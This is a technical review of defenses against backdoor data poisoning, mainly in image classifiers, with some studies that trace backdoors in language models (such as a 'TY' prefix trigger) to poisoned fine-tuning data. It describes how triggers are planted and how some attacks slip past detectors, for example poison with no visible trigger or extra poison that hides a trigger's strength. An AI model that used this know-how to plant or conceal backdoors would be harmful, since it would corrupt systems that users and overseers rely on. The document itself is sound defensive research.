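Khaddaj and colleagues tried the method on four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks. Some triggers were small marks in a corner, such as a black pixel or a 3 × 3 black square. Another trigger had three marks. Each poisoned training image carried one of them, and the attacker used all three together at test time. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. They then removed the 10% of the training set with the highest scores, or 20% in experiment 2.

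| Experiment | Attack | Share poisoned | Accuracy on triggered images before removal | Accuracy on triggered images after removal | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.90% | 85.06% | 87.94% | 0.81% |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 12.92% | 83.13% | 96.38% | 1.44% |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.57% | 84.11% | 50.49% | 1.18% |
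| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 10.67% | 83.72% | 99.21% | 2.30% |
| 5 | Clean-label, perturbed | 1.5% | 75.58% | 83.72% | 15.66% | 0.92% |
| 6 | Clean-label, perturbed | 5% | 41.89% | 84.79% | 58.57% | 0.77% |
| 7 | Clean-label, unperturbed | 5% | 71.68% | 84.02% | 26.09% | 3.56% |
| 8 | Clean-label, unperturbed | 10% | 52.08% | 84.66% | 50.62% | 3.42% |

In every case, the new model classified triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones. The method worked about equally well on correctly labelled and wrongly labelled poison. Its main attraction is that it doesn't depend on finding a contradiction between an image and its label.

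The defense removes a lot of clean data. In experiment 1, the attacker had poisoned 750 images and the defender removed 5,000, so at least 85% of the removed images were clean. In experiment 2, at least 7,500 of the 10,000 removed images were clean. Accuracy on clean test images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In experiment 8, the defender removed as many images as the attacker had poisoned, so for each clean image removed, one poisoned image remained in the data.

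A defender only has to remove enough poisoned images that the number left falls in the part of the output function where the trigger does not yet work. Khaddaj and colleagues measured how well their scores separate poisoned images from clean ones by the AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Their figures ranged from 74.4% in experiment 3 to 95.5% in experiment 8. An AUROC of 74.4% implies that at least about 125 of the 750 poisoned images ranked below the top tenth and stayed in the training set, yet the attack still failed almost completely.

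#### Comparison with four other defenses

Khaddaj and colleagues compared their method with four others. Three of them, activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, look for outliers in a network's internal representation of the training data. On the dirty-label attack in experiment 1, the attack success rate after these defenses was still 88%, 74% and 88%, respectively. On the perturbed clean-label attacks, however, spectral signatures reduced the success rate to less than 1%.

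Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model with clean ones, was a stronger competitor. In experiments 1 to 6 the attack succeeded at most 0.75% of the time against it, less often than against Khaddaj and colleagues' method, and its models were more accurate on clean images in all eight experiments. It did worse only against the unperturbed clean-label attacks, which succeeded 9.9% of the time compared with 3.6% in experiment 7, and 26.1% compared with 3.4% in experiment 8. The poisoned images in these attacks are ordinary pictures of airplanes with a mark in the corner, so they do help a model recognise clean airplanes. The comparison supports removing the strongest feature when the defender knows nothing about the attack. For a defender who expects poisoned examples to be mislabelled, inverse self-paced learning was better and needed no datamodels.

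#### Did the experiments test the assumption?

Before running the search, Khaddaj and colleagues checked whether the trigger was the strongest feature. They took the true list of poisoned images and used the datamodels to estimate how much one more poisoned image would raise the margin on each training example. This estimate separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 97% in seven of the eight experiments.

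The result shows that poisoned images respond to other poisoned images and clean images don't. The assumption is that no other group of the same size responds more strongly to its own members, which this result doesn't test. Images of a rare breed, for example, might pass the same check. The search provides better evidence because it considers groups of every composition without using the list of poisoned images. If many natural groups were stronger than the planted one, the search would have returned those groups instead. But the search is approximate and the defender removes a tenth of the data, so it could succeed even if a few natural groups were stronger.

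### When the model has already learned the trigger

Experiment 2 was the exception, with an AUROC of only 60.9%, even though its attack succeeded on 96% of images. The attacker had poisoned 2,500 images, so random halves of the training set contained about 1,250 of them. The margin is flat across the range that Khaddaj and colleagues plot, from 1,228 to 1,242 poisoned images. The models had already learned the trigger, so adding another poisoned image did not increase the margin, and the measured strength was zero.

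Khaddaj and colleagues then trained models on random 30% subsets of the data, each containing about 750 poisoned images. With that many, one more poisoned image still made a difference, and the AUROC rose to 99.34%. Factors other than the number of poisoned images also matter. Experiment 4 also had 2,500 poisoned images and an even higher success rate, but training on random halves of its data gave an AUROC of 97.7%.

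The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned. A real defender can't calculate this AUROC and would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which is right. Each size requires a new collection of models, and smaller subsets need more of them. For their datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million models on 10% subsets of CIFAR-10, five times as many as on 50% subsets. An attacker who knows that the defender uses 50% subsets could poison extra images to hide the trigger's strength, although a larger attack is easier to notice in other ways.

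*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds a related theoretical limit on what attackers gain by making a trigger more prominent. In that paper, "strength" means the size of the change to the input, not the effect of one more example. For a family of simple classifiers on idealised data, attack success rises with the size of the training trigger up to a point and then declines. Very large triggers push the training loss into its tail. Experiments with a deeper network showed the same rise and decline. A trigger that is extremely easy to learn is therefore not always the most effective, and in experiment 2 an effective trigger didn't look strong.

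### What the guarantee covers

Khaddaj and colleagues' Lemma 2 says that if the gap δ in the assumption is large enough, the group with the largest sum is exactly the set of poisoned examples. The stated condition is

δ > 2p · C · ε^½ · n^¼.

The factor p is a matter of bookkeeping. The assumption defines δ as a gap between strengths, and a strength is an average over the p examples in a support. The proof instead compares sums over those p examples and uses a different symbol, δ*, for the gap between them. Each sum can be wrong by p times the error in Lemma 1, which is where the p comes from. As δ* is p times δ, dividing both sides by p gives a milder condition on the gap between averages:

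δ > 2C · ε^½ · n^¼.

The lemma as printed is still true, but with the δ from the assumption, it requires a gap p times larger than necessary, or 750 times larger in experiment 1.

Even the milder condition is hard to meet. For random halves, working through the proof gives a C between 1 and 2. If the trigger has a strength of 0.01 and the next strongest feature has a strength of zero, the datamodels' typical error would have to be below about 0.0002. A correlation slightly above 0.99 between predicted and actual margins is far from enough to guarantee that. Khaddaj and colleagues report no value of ε for their experiments, so the good results in the table support the method but don't show that the theorem applied.

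#### Groups that are nearly the poisoned set

Defining a feature as any yes-or-no test on an image creates a deeper difficulty. For any group of p different images, the test "is this one of those p images?" is a feature, and the group is its support. The trigger must therefore be stronger than the feature defined by any other group of p images, including groups that differ from the poisoned set by a single image.

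Suppose poisoned images have an average weight m for one another and all other weights are zero. The trigger's strength is then about m. Now replace one poisoned image with a clean one. Of the p² pairs in the new group, (p − 1)² consist of two poisoned images, so its strength is about

m(1 − 1/p)² ≈ m(1 − 2/p).

The gap is only 2m/p. With m = 0.01 and p = 750, it is about 0.00003. The guarantee would then apply only if the datamodels' error were less than a millionth. Without some restriction on features, the assumption can hold only with a gap too small to be useful.

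Khaddaj and colleagues suggest in a footnote that φ be restricted to "valid" features, which deals with this problem in principle. If "contains a red square" is valid and "is one of these 750 images" is not, the near-copies no longer count as rivals. But the search considers every group of p examples, whether or not the group is the support of a valid feature. A restricted version of Lemma 2 would show that the poisoned set beats the supports of other valid features, but the search could still return a group that isn't the support of any valid feature. To make the proof fit, one would have to either confine the search to valid features, which nobody knows how to list, or weaken the conclusion.

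A weaker conclusion would be enough for a defender, since little is lost if the search returns 749 of the 750 poisoned images and one clean one. In the simplified example, a group in which a share q of the images is poisoned has a strength of about q²m. At q = 0.9 this is 0.81m, which leaves a gap of nearly a fifth of the trigger's strength. A proof that the search finds at least 90% of the poisoned images could therefore work with a far larger gap than a proof that it finds all of them. Groups of natural images that strongly support one another could still rival the trigger in strength.

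### When a rare class is the strongest feature

CIFAR-10 has few obvious natural features that could rival a backdoor trigger in strength. Its ten classes have 5,000 training images each, so a model that loses 50 pictures of horses can still learn about horses from the rest. Many real datasets, however, have a few common classes and many rare ones.

A collection of 50,000 wildlife photographs might include 100 of okapis, relatives of the giraffe with striped legs. A model trained without any okapis never classifies one correctly. Training on each okapi picture helps the model classify the others, while training on pictures of lions hardly helps. In the table of weights, the okapis form a small block of large entries, just as poisoned images do. The rare dog breed that Khaddaj and colleagues give as an example of a strong feature has the same structure.

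The method ranks the examples and removes the top tenth whether or not anybody poisoned the data, so it cannot return a finding of no attack. If the okapis rank highly, the new model will not recognise okapis at all. Average accuracy would hardly fall, because okapis make up only 0.2% of the pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues report average accuracy and don't describe which clean images the method removed. They also don't run it on a clean training set, which would show what it removes when there is no attack.

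They would answer that a defender who finds a feature stronger than the trigger has found a more effective trigger. That is fair if the defender only wants to leave nothing an attacker can exploit. But the owner of a wildlife classifier wants it to recognise okapis and has no use for red squares. A defender can't tell from the weights which features the owner wants or whether somebody planted the pattern.

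A person could make the distinction by looking at the highest-ranked images, keeping 100 okapis but removing 100 unrelated pictures that contain the same square. The method would narrow down what this reviewer has to inspect, and the reviewer would supply the knowledge of what the classifier is for. The cats in hats would still be a hard case.

The assumption also allows for only one trigger at a time, because two features with supports of the same size can't both be the strongest. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that existing defenses fail when a training set contains several backdoors at once, and proposes one that looks for unusual changes in an example's loss during training. Khaddaj and colleagues' scores combine thousands of searches from different starting points. Some of those searches might end on a second trigger, but each of their eight experiments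 had only one attack.

### Cheaper ways to measure influence

Training 100,000 models to clean one training set is practical for small images but not for large models. *Code for "Rethinking Backdoor Attacks"* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) includes only the submatrix search, so users have to supply the table of weights themselves. On their blog, Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that other data attribution methods, which trace a model's output back to training examples, could replace datamodels, and they give TRAK as an example.

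*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that TRAK saves work by approximating the network with a simpler problem that has a convenient solution, compressing the network's many parameters by random projection, and averaging the results from a modest number of trained models. *TRAK* (2023) reports results about as good as those of datamodels, using on average less than a hundredth of the computation. Khaddaj and colleagues used 16 processors for about a day, or nearly 400 processor-hours, so a saving on that scale would reduce the total to about four processor-hours. The size of the table would still be a problem, because for ImageNet, which has more than a million images, it would have over a trillion entries.

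Newer attribution methods have found poisoned examples in several experiments, usually by starting from an input that already triggers the backdoor. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) gave each class its own 3 × 3 pattern of black and white pixels and put it on 50 training images per class, which totaled 1% of the training set. Given a test image with a trigger, the new method retrieved the matching poisoned images almost perfectly. Older influence-based methods, which estimate each training example's effect from a trained model, performed poorly.

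Two studies similarly traced backdoors in language models to poisoned training examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) took 5,000 fine-tuning instructions, added the prefix "TY" to 5% of them and changed the sentiment of their responses. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, its method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. *Daunce* (2025) applied attribution to GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, commercial models whose weights are not public. For prompts that triggered the backdoor, the training examples it ranked as most influential consistently included poisoned ones.

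These methods suit an investigator who has seen the model misbehave and wants to know why. The defender in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments has no input known to contain the trigger. Because the poisoned training images contain it, their method treats every training image as a possible triggered input. The newer methods could in principle do the same by calculating the influence of every training example on every other and running the submatrix search on the resulting table. This might not work even if the methods retrieve poisoned examples well from a known trigger, because the search must also distinguish the poisoned group from every natural group whose members improve the model's performance on one another.

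*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) avoids the need for a known trigger in another way, by using attribution to pick out anomalous inputs. It tests this on seven attacks from BackdoorBench, including image warping and triggers that differ from one picture to the next. The method requires trusted examples that the model has not trained on. For a road-sign dataset, the researchers set aside 3,157 test images. These examples give the defender a standard of normal behaviour that the poisoned training set can't provide, but someone has to be sure that they are clean.

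## What other training-data detectors assume

Other detectors that search a training set each rely on poisoned examples having some property that clean ones lack, rather than looking for the set's strongest feature. They miss attacks without that property and raise false alarms on clean examples that have it.

### Poisoned examples that stand apart inside the network

Before its final layer picks a class, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that the poisoned images in a class have a different average representation from the clean ones. They expect this because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training should amplify it. Their method works as follows:

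1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. Take all examples with one label and subtract their average representation, R̄, from the representation R(x) of each.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
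6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on what remains.

If the poisoned images form a distant group, the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from the clean images towards them, and they get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups well if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The two averages must be at least 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned and at least 24.5σ apart if 1% is, because a smaller group has to be farther from the clean examples to determine the direction of greatest variation.

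The method can work when this condition fails. For an attack in which Tran and colleagues labelled planes as birds, their published measurements imply a distance of about 4σ if they added 500 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones, as in their plots. The lemma would require about 8σ, although they say they did not try to find the best constants.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers such as a single pixel or a small X, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The method usually left ten or fewer of these images in the training set. In the worst of their main results, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images, so the separation between poisoned and clean images comes from what the network learns.

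Others had less success with the method. It failed to stop most of Khaddaj and colleagues' dirty-label attacks. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, tried it on 24 dirty-label attacks and got the attack success rate below 1% in only one, or in nine when they trained the final models for twice as long.

Two related methods look for the same separation. Activation clustering, as Jin and colleagues describe it, divides the representations into two clusters and discards the smaller one. SPECTRE first estimates the variation among examples, using a method that a few outliers can't distort much, which makes the poisoned group easier to see. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on an attack against methods that compress a dataset into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE sometimes worked well on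 photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image collection.

#### When the separation is missing

Attackers can design poisoned examples that aren't separated from clean ones in the representation, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that such attacks succeed against this type of defense.

Work on language models also gives some reason to doubt that triggers are always distinct from naturally learned features. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose planted triggers make them switch to another language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language in ordinary use. The overlap, measured as the number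 of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing components and don't form new circuits. The overlap is better evidence that the triggers use existing components than that they form no new circuits, since at least four of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. Poisoned examples might have distinctive representations even if the model processes them with ordinary components, so the finding doesn't show that spectral signatures would fail on these models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process code. Every attack it tested could reach a 100% success rate with only 1% of the data poisoned.

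A natural subgroup can also differ sharply from the rest of its class. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and found that the method still removed almost all the poisoned images. The method can therefore work on a varied class, but this experiment doesn't test how it treats a small natural group, because cats and dogs each make up half of the class. If 5% of the pictures in a class of dogs were pencil drawings, their average representation might well be far from that of the photographs, and the lemma's condition would then hold for the drawings as it does for a planted trigger.

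### Poisoned examples that don't help with clean ones

Jin and colleagues look at the effect of training on an example instead of its representation. Practice with horses labelled "airplane" shouldn't make a model better at classifying clean pictures, and practice with clean pictures shouldn't teach it to call a horse with a red square an airplane. To measure this, they define

ε(S | T; α) = the average error on S of a model trained on a random share α of S and T together.

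If T is empty, this error is called the self-expansion error of S, written ε(S; α). It is low when a model can learn the whole of S from a sample of it. T is compatible with S if ε(S | T; α) ≤ ε(S; α), meaning that mixing in T does not raise the error on S. It is incompatible if the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a group S consists of a clean part A and a poisoned part B, and that every subset of one is incompatible with every subset of the other. The error on S is the weighted average of the errors on its parts, so

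|S| · ε(S; α) = |A| · ε(A | B; α) + |B| · ε(B | A; α) ≥ |A| · ε(A; α) + |B| · ε(B; α).

At least one part must therefore have an error no higher than the whole group's, so the smallest group with the lowest possible error is either all clean or all poisoned. This theorem is not very useful on its own, because a model trained on one image will usually classify that image correctly, which means a single image can be such a group. The practical method avoids this problem by fixing the size of the groups.

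Inverse self-paced learning is the strongest competitor in Khaddaj and colleagues' comparison. For CIFAR-10, it trains a model on a random quarter of the current group, measures the loss on every image and keeps the images with the lowest loss. It repeats this with a shrinking group until about 12% of the images remain, sets them aside and starts again on the rest. Three runs produce 24 groups. A model trained on each group then votes on the class of every image. An image stays in the training set if the most common vote matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half for its class. As long as most of the data is clean, models trained on clean groups should outvote the others.

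Jin and colleagues count a defense as successful if the trigger changes fewer than 1% of the model's correct answers to the attacker's target. Their defense succeeded in 134 of 165 cases, including 22 of 24 dirty-label attacks that turned one class into another. The next best defense succeeded in five of those 24. Their defense did less well against larger triggers, such as a copyright sign blended into a corner of a CIFAR-10 image, where it succeeded in 12 of 24 cases. It also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about two percentage points.

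#### Clean-label poison that helps

Clean-label attacks only partly fit the assumption, because a poisoned image labelled "airplane" still shows an airplane. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy as they added Turner and colleagues' perturbed images to the training data. Average accuracy on clean images fell, as the assumption requires, but accuracy on the target class rose. They suggest that the perturbed airplanes taught the model to recognise harder airplane images, but also to mistake some birds and trucks for airplanes. The poison is thus incompatible with the clean data as a whole but compatible with the clean images of its own class.

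The defense therefore missed many of these images. In one case, the attacker had poisoned 1,000 images and 731 stayed in the training set, yet the attack's success rate fell from 68.6% to 0.9%. In another, 633 stayed and the attack still worked 20.3% of the time. The defense succeeded in 41 of the 45 clean-label cases, but in at least 13 of those 41, the attack had a success rate below 1% without any defense. Excluding them gives a fairer figure of about 28 of 32.

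Unperturbed airplane images with a mark in the corner fit the assumption even less well, and inverse self-paced learning performed worst against them in Khaddaj and colleagues' comparison. The images of cats in hats would be even harder to detect, because correctly labeled photographs of real cats are useful training data.

### Predictions that stay the same when the image changes

STRIP, the blending test, assumes that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture, so that the model's answer stays the same. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, make pictures brighter instead. They multiply every pixel value by a number n, cut off anything above the maximum of 1, and calculate

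SPC(x) = the share of scales n for which the model gives n · x the same label as x.

Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is the fraction of scales at which an image keeps its label. An image that keeps its label at four of the scales 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 scores 0.8. The test marks an image as poisoned if its score is above a threshold. Guo and colleagues designed it for users who can only send inputs to somebody else's model and see the labels it returns, but a defender can also run it on a training set.

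In experiments with progressively brighter images, a backdoored model's confidence in its original answer fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for images with a trigger. A theorem supports this result for a simplified model in which the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers usually poison a few percent of the data or less, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

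*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao et al., 2024) shows how the test goes wrong. Suppose a white square has pixel values of 1 and its background has values of 0.2. Multiplying the image by 5, with values capped at 1, makes both 1, so the square disappears. A pure red square on the same grey background survives because its green and blue values stay 0 at any scale. The test therefore depends on the trigger's colour and background, which have little to do with whether somebody planted it.

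Clean images can also keep their labels when brightened, since a dark object remains visible and the model still recognises it. Guo and colleagues noticed that clean images of some classes score much higher than others and may be mistaken for poisoned ones. A defender who has a few clean images of each class adjusts each image's score for the typical score of clean images in the class the model predicts.

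In Pal and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the test with a threshold of 0.5 flagged 57% of images with a simple patch trigger and 19% of clean ones. When the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, the test flagged 13% of triggered images and 18% of clean ones, so it did worse than picking images at random.

#### Looking for one region that fixes the answer

Pal and colleagues' improved version searches for a mask, m, that covers the part of the image where the trigger acts. They subtract a small constant τ from the pixel values so that bright triggers survive the scaling better, and test

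xᵐ = (x − τ) ⊙ m

instead of the whole picture. An image gets +1 for each scale at which the label stays the same and −1 for each at which it changes. If the average is above zero, the method calls the image poisoned, so the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold.

Finding the mask requires a list of poisoned images, and finding those images requires the mask, so the method alternates between the two. It uses a list of suspected images to look for a small mask that keeps the model's predictions on them stable, then uses that mask to draw up a new list. The method also assumes that a single mask will work for all the poisoned images.

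On CIFAR-10, the method caught between 88% and 100% of the poisoned images in seven attacks, including one that warps the image slightly and one designed to avoid separation in the representation. It did poorly on DFST, an attack on a network's deeper features, with an AUROC of 57.5%, little better than guessing. A trigger of this kind may have no single region for the mask to find.

An attack can still work after a detector has caught most of the poisoned images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Pal and colleagues' method caught 93.5% of images with the blended trigger. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training set, so the poisoned images it missed made up about 0.65% of the set. A model retrained without the flagged images still gave the attacker's answer 89.3% of the time. But in Jin and colleagues' clean-label case, the attack failed even though almost three quarters of the poisoned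 images remained. The number of poisoned examples a model needs to learn a trigger varies from trigger to trigger.

### Poisoned examples that don't contain the trigger

A person looking for the red square, or any other repeated mark, assumes that the poisoned training images contain the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues' definition of the trigger's support depends on the same assumption, which can fail even though it seems obvious.

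In Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack that Jin and colleagues tested, the attacker makes small changes to pictures of dogs and leaves their labels correct. None of the training pictures contains the patch that serves as the trigger, but a model trained on them classifies horses as dogs when the patch is added at test time. The attacker chooses the changes so that their combined effect on training produces this response.

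In this attack, no training example contains the trigger. The strongest-feature assumption compares features with the same number of supporting examples, so it doesn't apply to a feature with none. The altered dog images may still share a faint pattern that a detector could find, but that pattern is not the trigger and would not reveal which patch activates the backdoor.

The attack is less reliable than the red square. Over 24 poisoned training sets, its average success rate was 49.1% with the attacker's training settings and 4.5% when Jin and colleagues used their own settings without any defense. To test their defense on a working attack, they cleaned the data and trained with the attacker's settings. The success rate fell from 49.1% to 14.1%, compared with 2.4% for models trained on clean data. Their method could help here because it depends on how an example affects training, not on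 any visible mark.

### Why the assumptions often hold

Most of the attacks in these papers add the same pattern, or the same kind of change, to a group of training examples, and many also mislabel those examples. Such attacks usually satisfy several of the assumptions. The trigger is present in the training data, a horse labelled "airplane" doesn't help the model recognise airplanes, and a pattern that reliably overrides the rest of the picture often still does so when the picture is brightened.

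This is partly because the attacker has to teach the model a response that clean data wouldn't, using relatively few examples. The easiest way to do that is to use a conspicuous pattern and contradictory labels. Jin and colleagues found that clean and poisoned data were generally incompatible across all three types of attack they measured. The masked scaling test ranked poisoned images above clean ones at least 90% of the time in seven of Pal and colleagues' eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Separation in the representation is less dependable, because spectral signatures performed so differently for different researchers.

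These success rates are for attacks published before the detectors were built. They are good evidence of how well the detectors work against an attacker who copies a published method, but weak evidence of how well they work against one who knows which detector the defender uses. The rates are also consistent with the two-histories argument, which rules out only detectors that rely on no assumptions.

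### What the detectors do to clean examples

A detector's errors on clean data matter even if it finds every poisoned example. The table gives the share of clean images that each method removed or flagged. The share for spectral signatures follows from the algorithm, and the others were measured.

| Method | Training data | Clean images removed or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, expecting 500 poisoned images | CIFAR-10 | At least 14% |
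| Inverse self-paced learning | CIFAR-10 | About 7–10% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | Ten classes of ImageNet | About 5–7% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | Road signs | About 1–3% |
| Plain scaling test | CIFAR-10 | About 18–19% |
| Masked scaling test | CIFAR-10 | About 10–16% |
| Masked scaling test | Two larger collections | Less than 1% |

The spectral signatures method removes so many clean images because it takes 750 from each of the ten classes, although the attacker has poisoned only one. At most 500 of the 7,500 removed images can be poisoned.

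When poison is rare, most of the flagged images are clean. Pal and colleagues' smallest attack poisoned 150 images, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10. The masked test caught about 136 of them but also flagged about 6,000 clean images, so about 98% of the flagged images were clean. Even with 5,000 poisoned images, removing everything the test flagged reduced accuracy on clean images from 88.4% to 81.4% for the simple patch attack. On Tiny ImageNet, where the test made fewer errors, removing the flagged images slightly raised accuracy for the same attack.

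Totals like these don't show which clean images a detector removes. Losing 7% of the images at random would do little harm, but several of these tests are likely to remove unusual examples. The spectral method removes whatever lies furthest from the class average. In inverse self-paced learning, models trained on small parts of the data vote on each image, and a model trained on few pencil drawings of dogs will often misclassify them. The scaling test may flag dark objects.

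The rules for removal also affect rare classes differently. The road-sign collection that Jin and colleagues used has between 150 and 1,500 training images per class. A defender who expected up to 100 poisoned images and followed Tran and colleagues' algorithm literally would remove 150 images from every class, including every image in the smallest one. Inverse self-paced learning protects a rare class better because it always keeps the half of each class with the lowest loss, but it doesn't protect a rare subgroup within a common class. If the drawings make up 5% of the dogs and have the highest losses, ordinary photographs will fill the protected half, and the method may remove every drawing.

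## What certified defenses guarantee, and their cost to rare features

A certified defense keeps every training example and limits how much any small group of them can affect the model's answer. A detector may throw out pencil drawings of dogs because it has to pick out suspicious examples, which a certified defense doesn't do. It treats a pasted hat and a photographed hat the same way, so it works even where the two-histories argument rules out detection. But it also limits the influence of a few honest examples as much as that of a few poisoned ones.

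### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote:

1. Calculate a number from each training example with a fixed rule, a hash function. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide that number by k, the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the example's part.
3. Train one model on each part.
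4. Show a new input to all k models and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in the list of classes.

The hash must depend only on the example. If it used the example's position in the dataset, an attacker could insert one image at the top, which would shift all the others into different parts and change every model. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.

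With these precautions, inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If n_c models vote for the winning class c, the answer can't change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

ρ = ⌊ ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n_c′ + 1[c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋.

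Here 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the other class c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Suppose that 150 of 250 models vote "airplane", 60 vote "bird" and the other 40 are split among other classes. If 45 changes each move a vote from "airplane" to "bird", the 90-vote gap closes and both classes have 105 votes. "Airplane" wins the tie because it comes first in CIFAR-10's list of classes, so the certificate is 45. If "bird" won ties, the certificate would be 44.

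Altering an image counts as two changes because it deletes the old version from one part and inserts a new version, which may have a different pixel total and so belong in another part. A certificate of 45 covers 45 inserted images but only 22 altered ones. The red-square attack altered 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. Since a certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, even when all the models agree, covering that attack would take at least 2,000 parts of 25 images each.

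The theorem compares two training sets and doesn't depend on which of them is clean. In the example, the defender learns that any training set within 45 changes of the one used would have given the same answer. If the attacker made no more than 45 changes, the clean set is one of those sets. If the attacker made 1,000, most of the models may have learned the trigger, and the defense could certify "airplane" by a wide margin for a horse with a red square. The defender has to assume a limit on the size of the attack, because the size can't be determined from the votes.

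### More models with less data each

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, road signs and CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

| Training data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
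| Digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model is trained on about 200 photographs, or 20 per class. The vote is right 55.65% of the time, while a single model that Fowl and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 scored 94.56%. The certificate of 5 corresponds to a gap of about ten votes, far smaller than the 90 in the example. Adding parts raises the highest possible certificate but makes each model worse. On CIFAR-10, 250 parts gave lower accuracy and a smaller certificate than 50.

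Computing time is less of an obstacle. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained narrower networks as the voting models on a reduced-resolution ImageNet. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network, although classifying images took longer. But a vote among 16 models can certify a prediction against at most eight changes to a training set of 1.28 million images.

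The figures are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because the images are trustworthy and every model can learn from all of them without labels, then use the labels from its own part. With 250 parts, this version classified 90.33% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified half of them against 124 changed labels. It suits attacks like the one with jeans, in which Wenger and colleagues relabelled pictures without editing them, but it doesn't cover pasted triggers.

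Later work has improved on the basic scheme. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models and obtains stronger guarantees. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the voting models to tighten the guarantees against changed labels. It finds that robust models can give stronger guarantees when the training data is split into a few parts than when it is split into very many.

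### Why a rare feature loses the vote

Suppose a dataset with ten animal classes includes 20 okapis labeled "giraffe", and a model trained without okapis classifies them as zebras because of their striped legs. If the dataset is split into 250 parts and one model is trained on each, at most 20 models have an okapi in their training data. At best, 20 models will vote "giraffe" on a new okapi and 230 will vote "zebra".

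If an attacker inserts 20 pictures of horses with red squares, labelled "airplane", at most 20 models can learn the trigger, and the other 230 still vote "horse". Likewise, at most 20 models can learn from 20 pictures of okapis, so they are outvoted too. The attacker even has a slight advantage, because they can adjust pixel values so that the 20 pictures reach 20 different parts, while 20 okapi pictures assigned at random would reach about 19 on average.

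Certified defenses that don't use a vote have the same limit. If a model needs 20 particular training images to answer correctly, no method can certify that answer against 20 deletions. The vote of 230 to 20 certifies "zebra" against about 105 changes. Deleting all the okapis would take only 20, so the certificate proves that the okapis made no difference to the answer.

#### How much accuracy depends on rare examples

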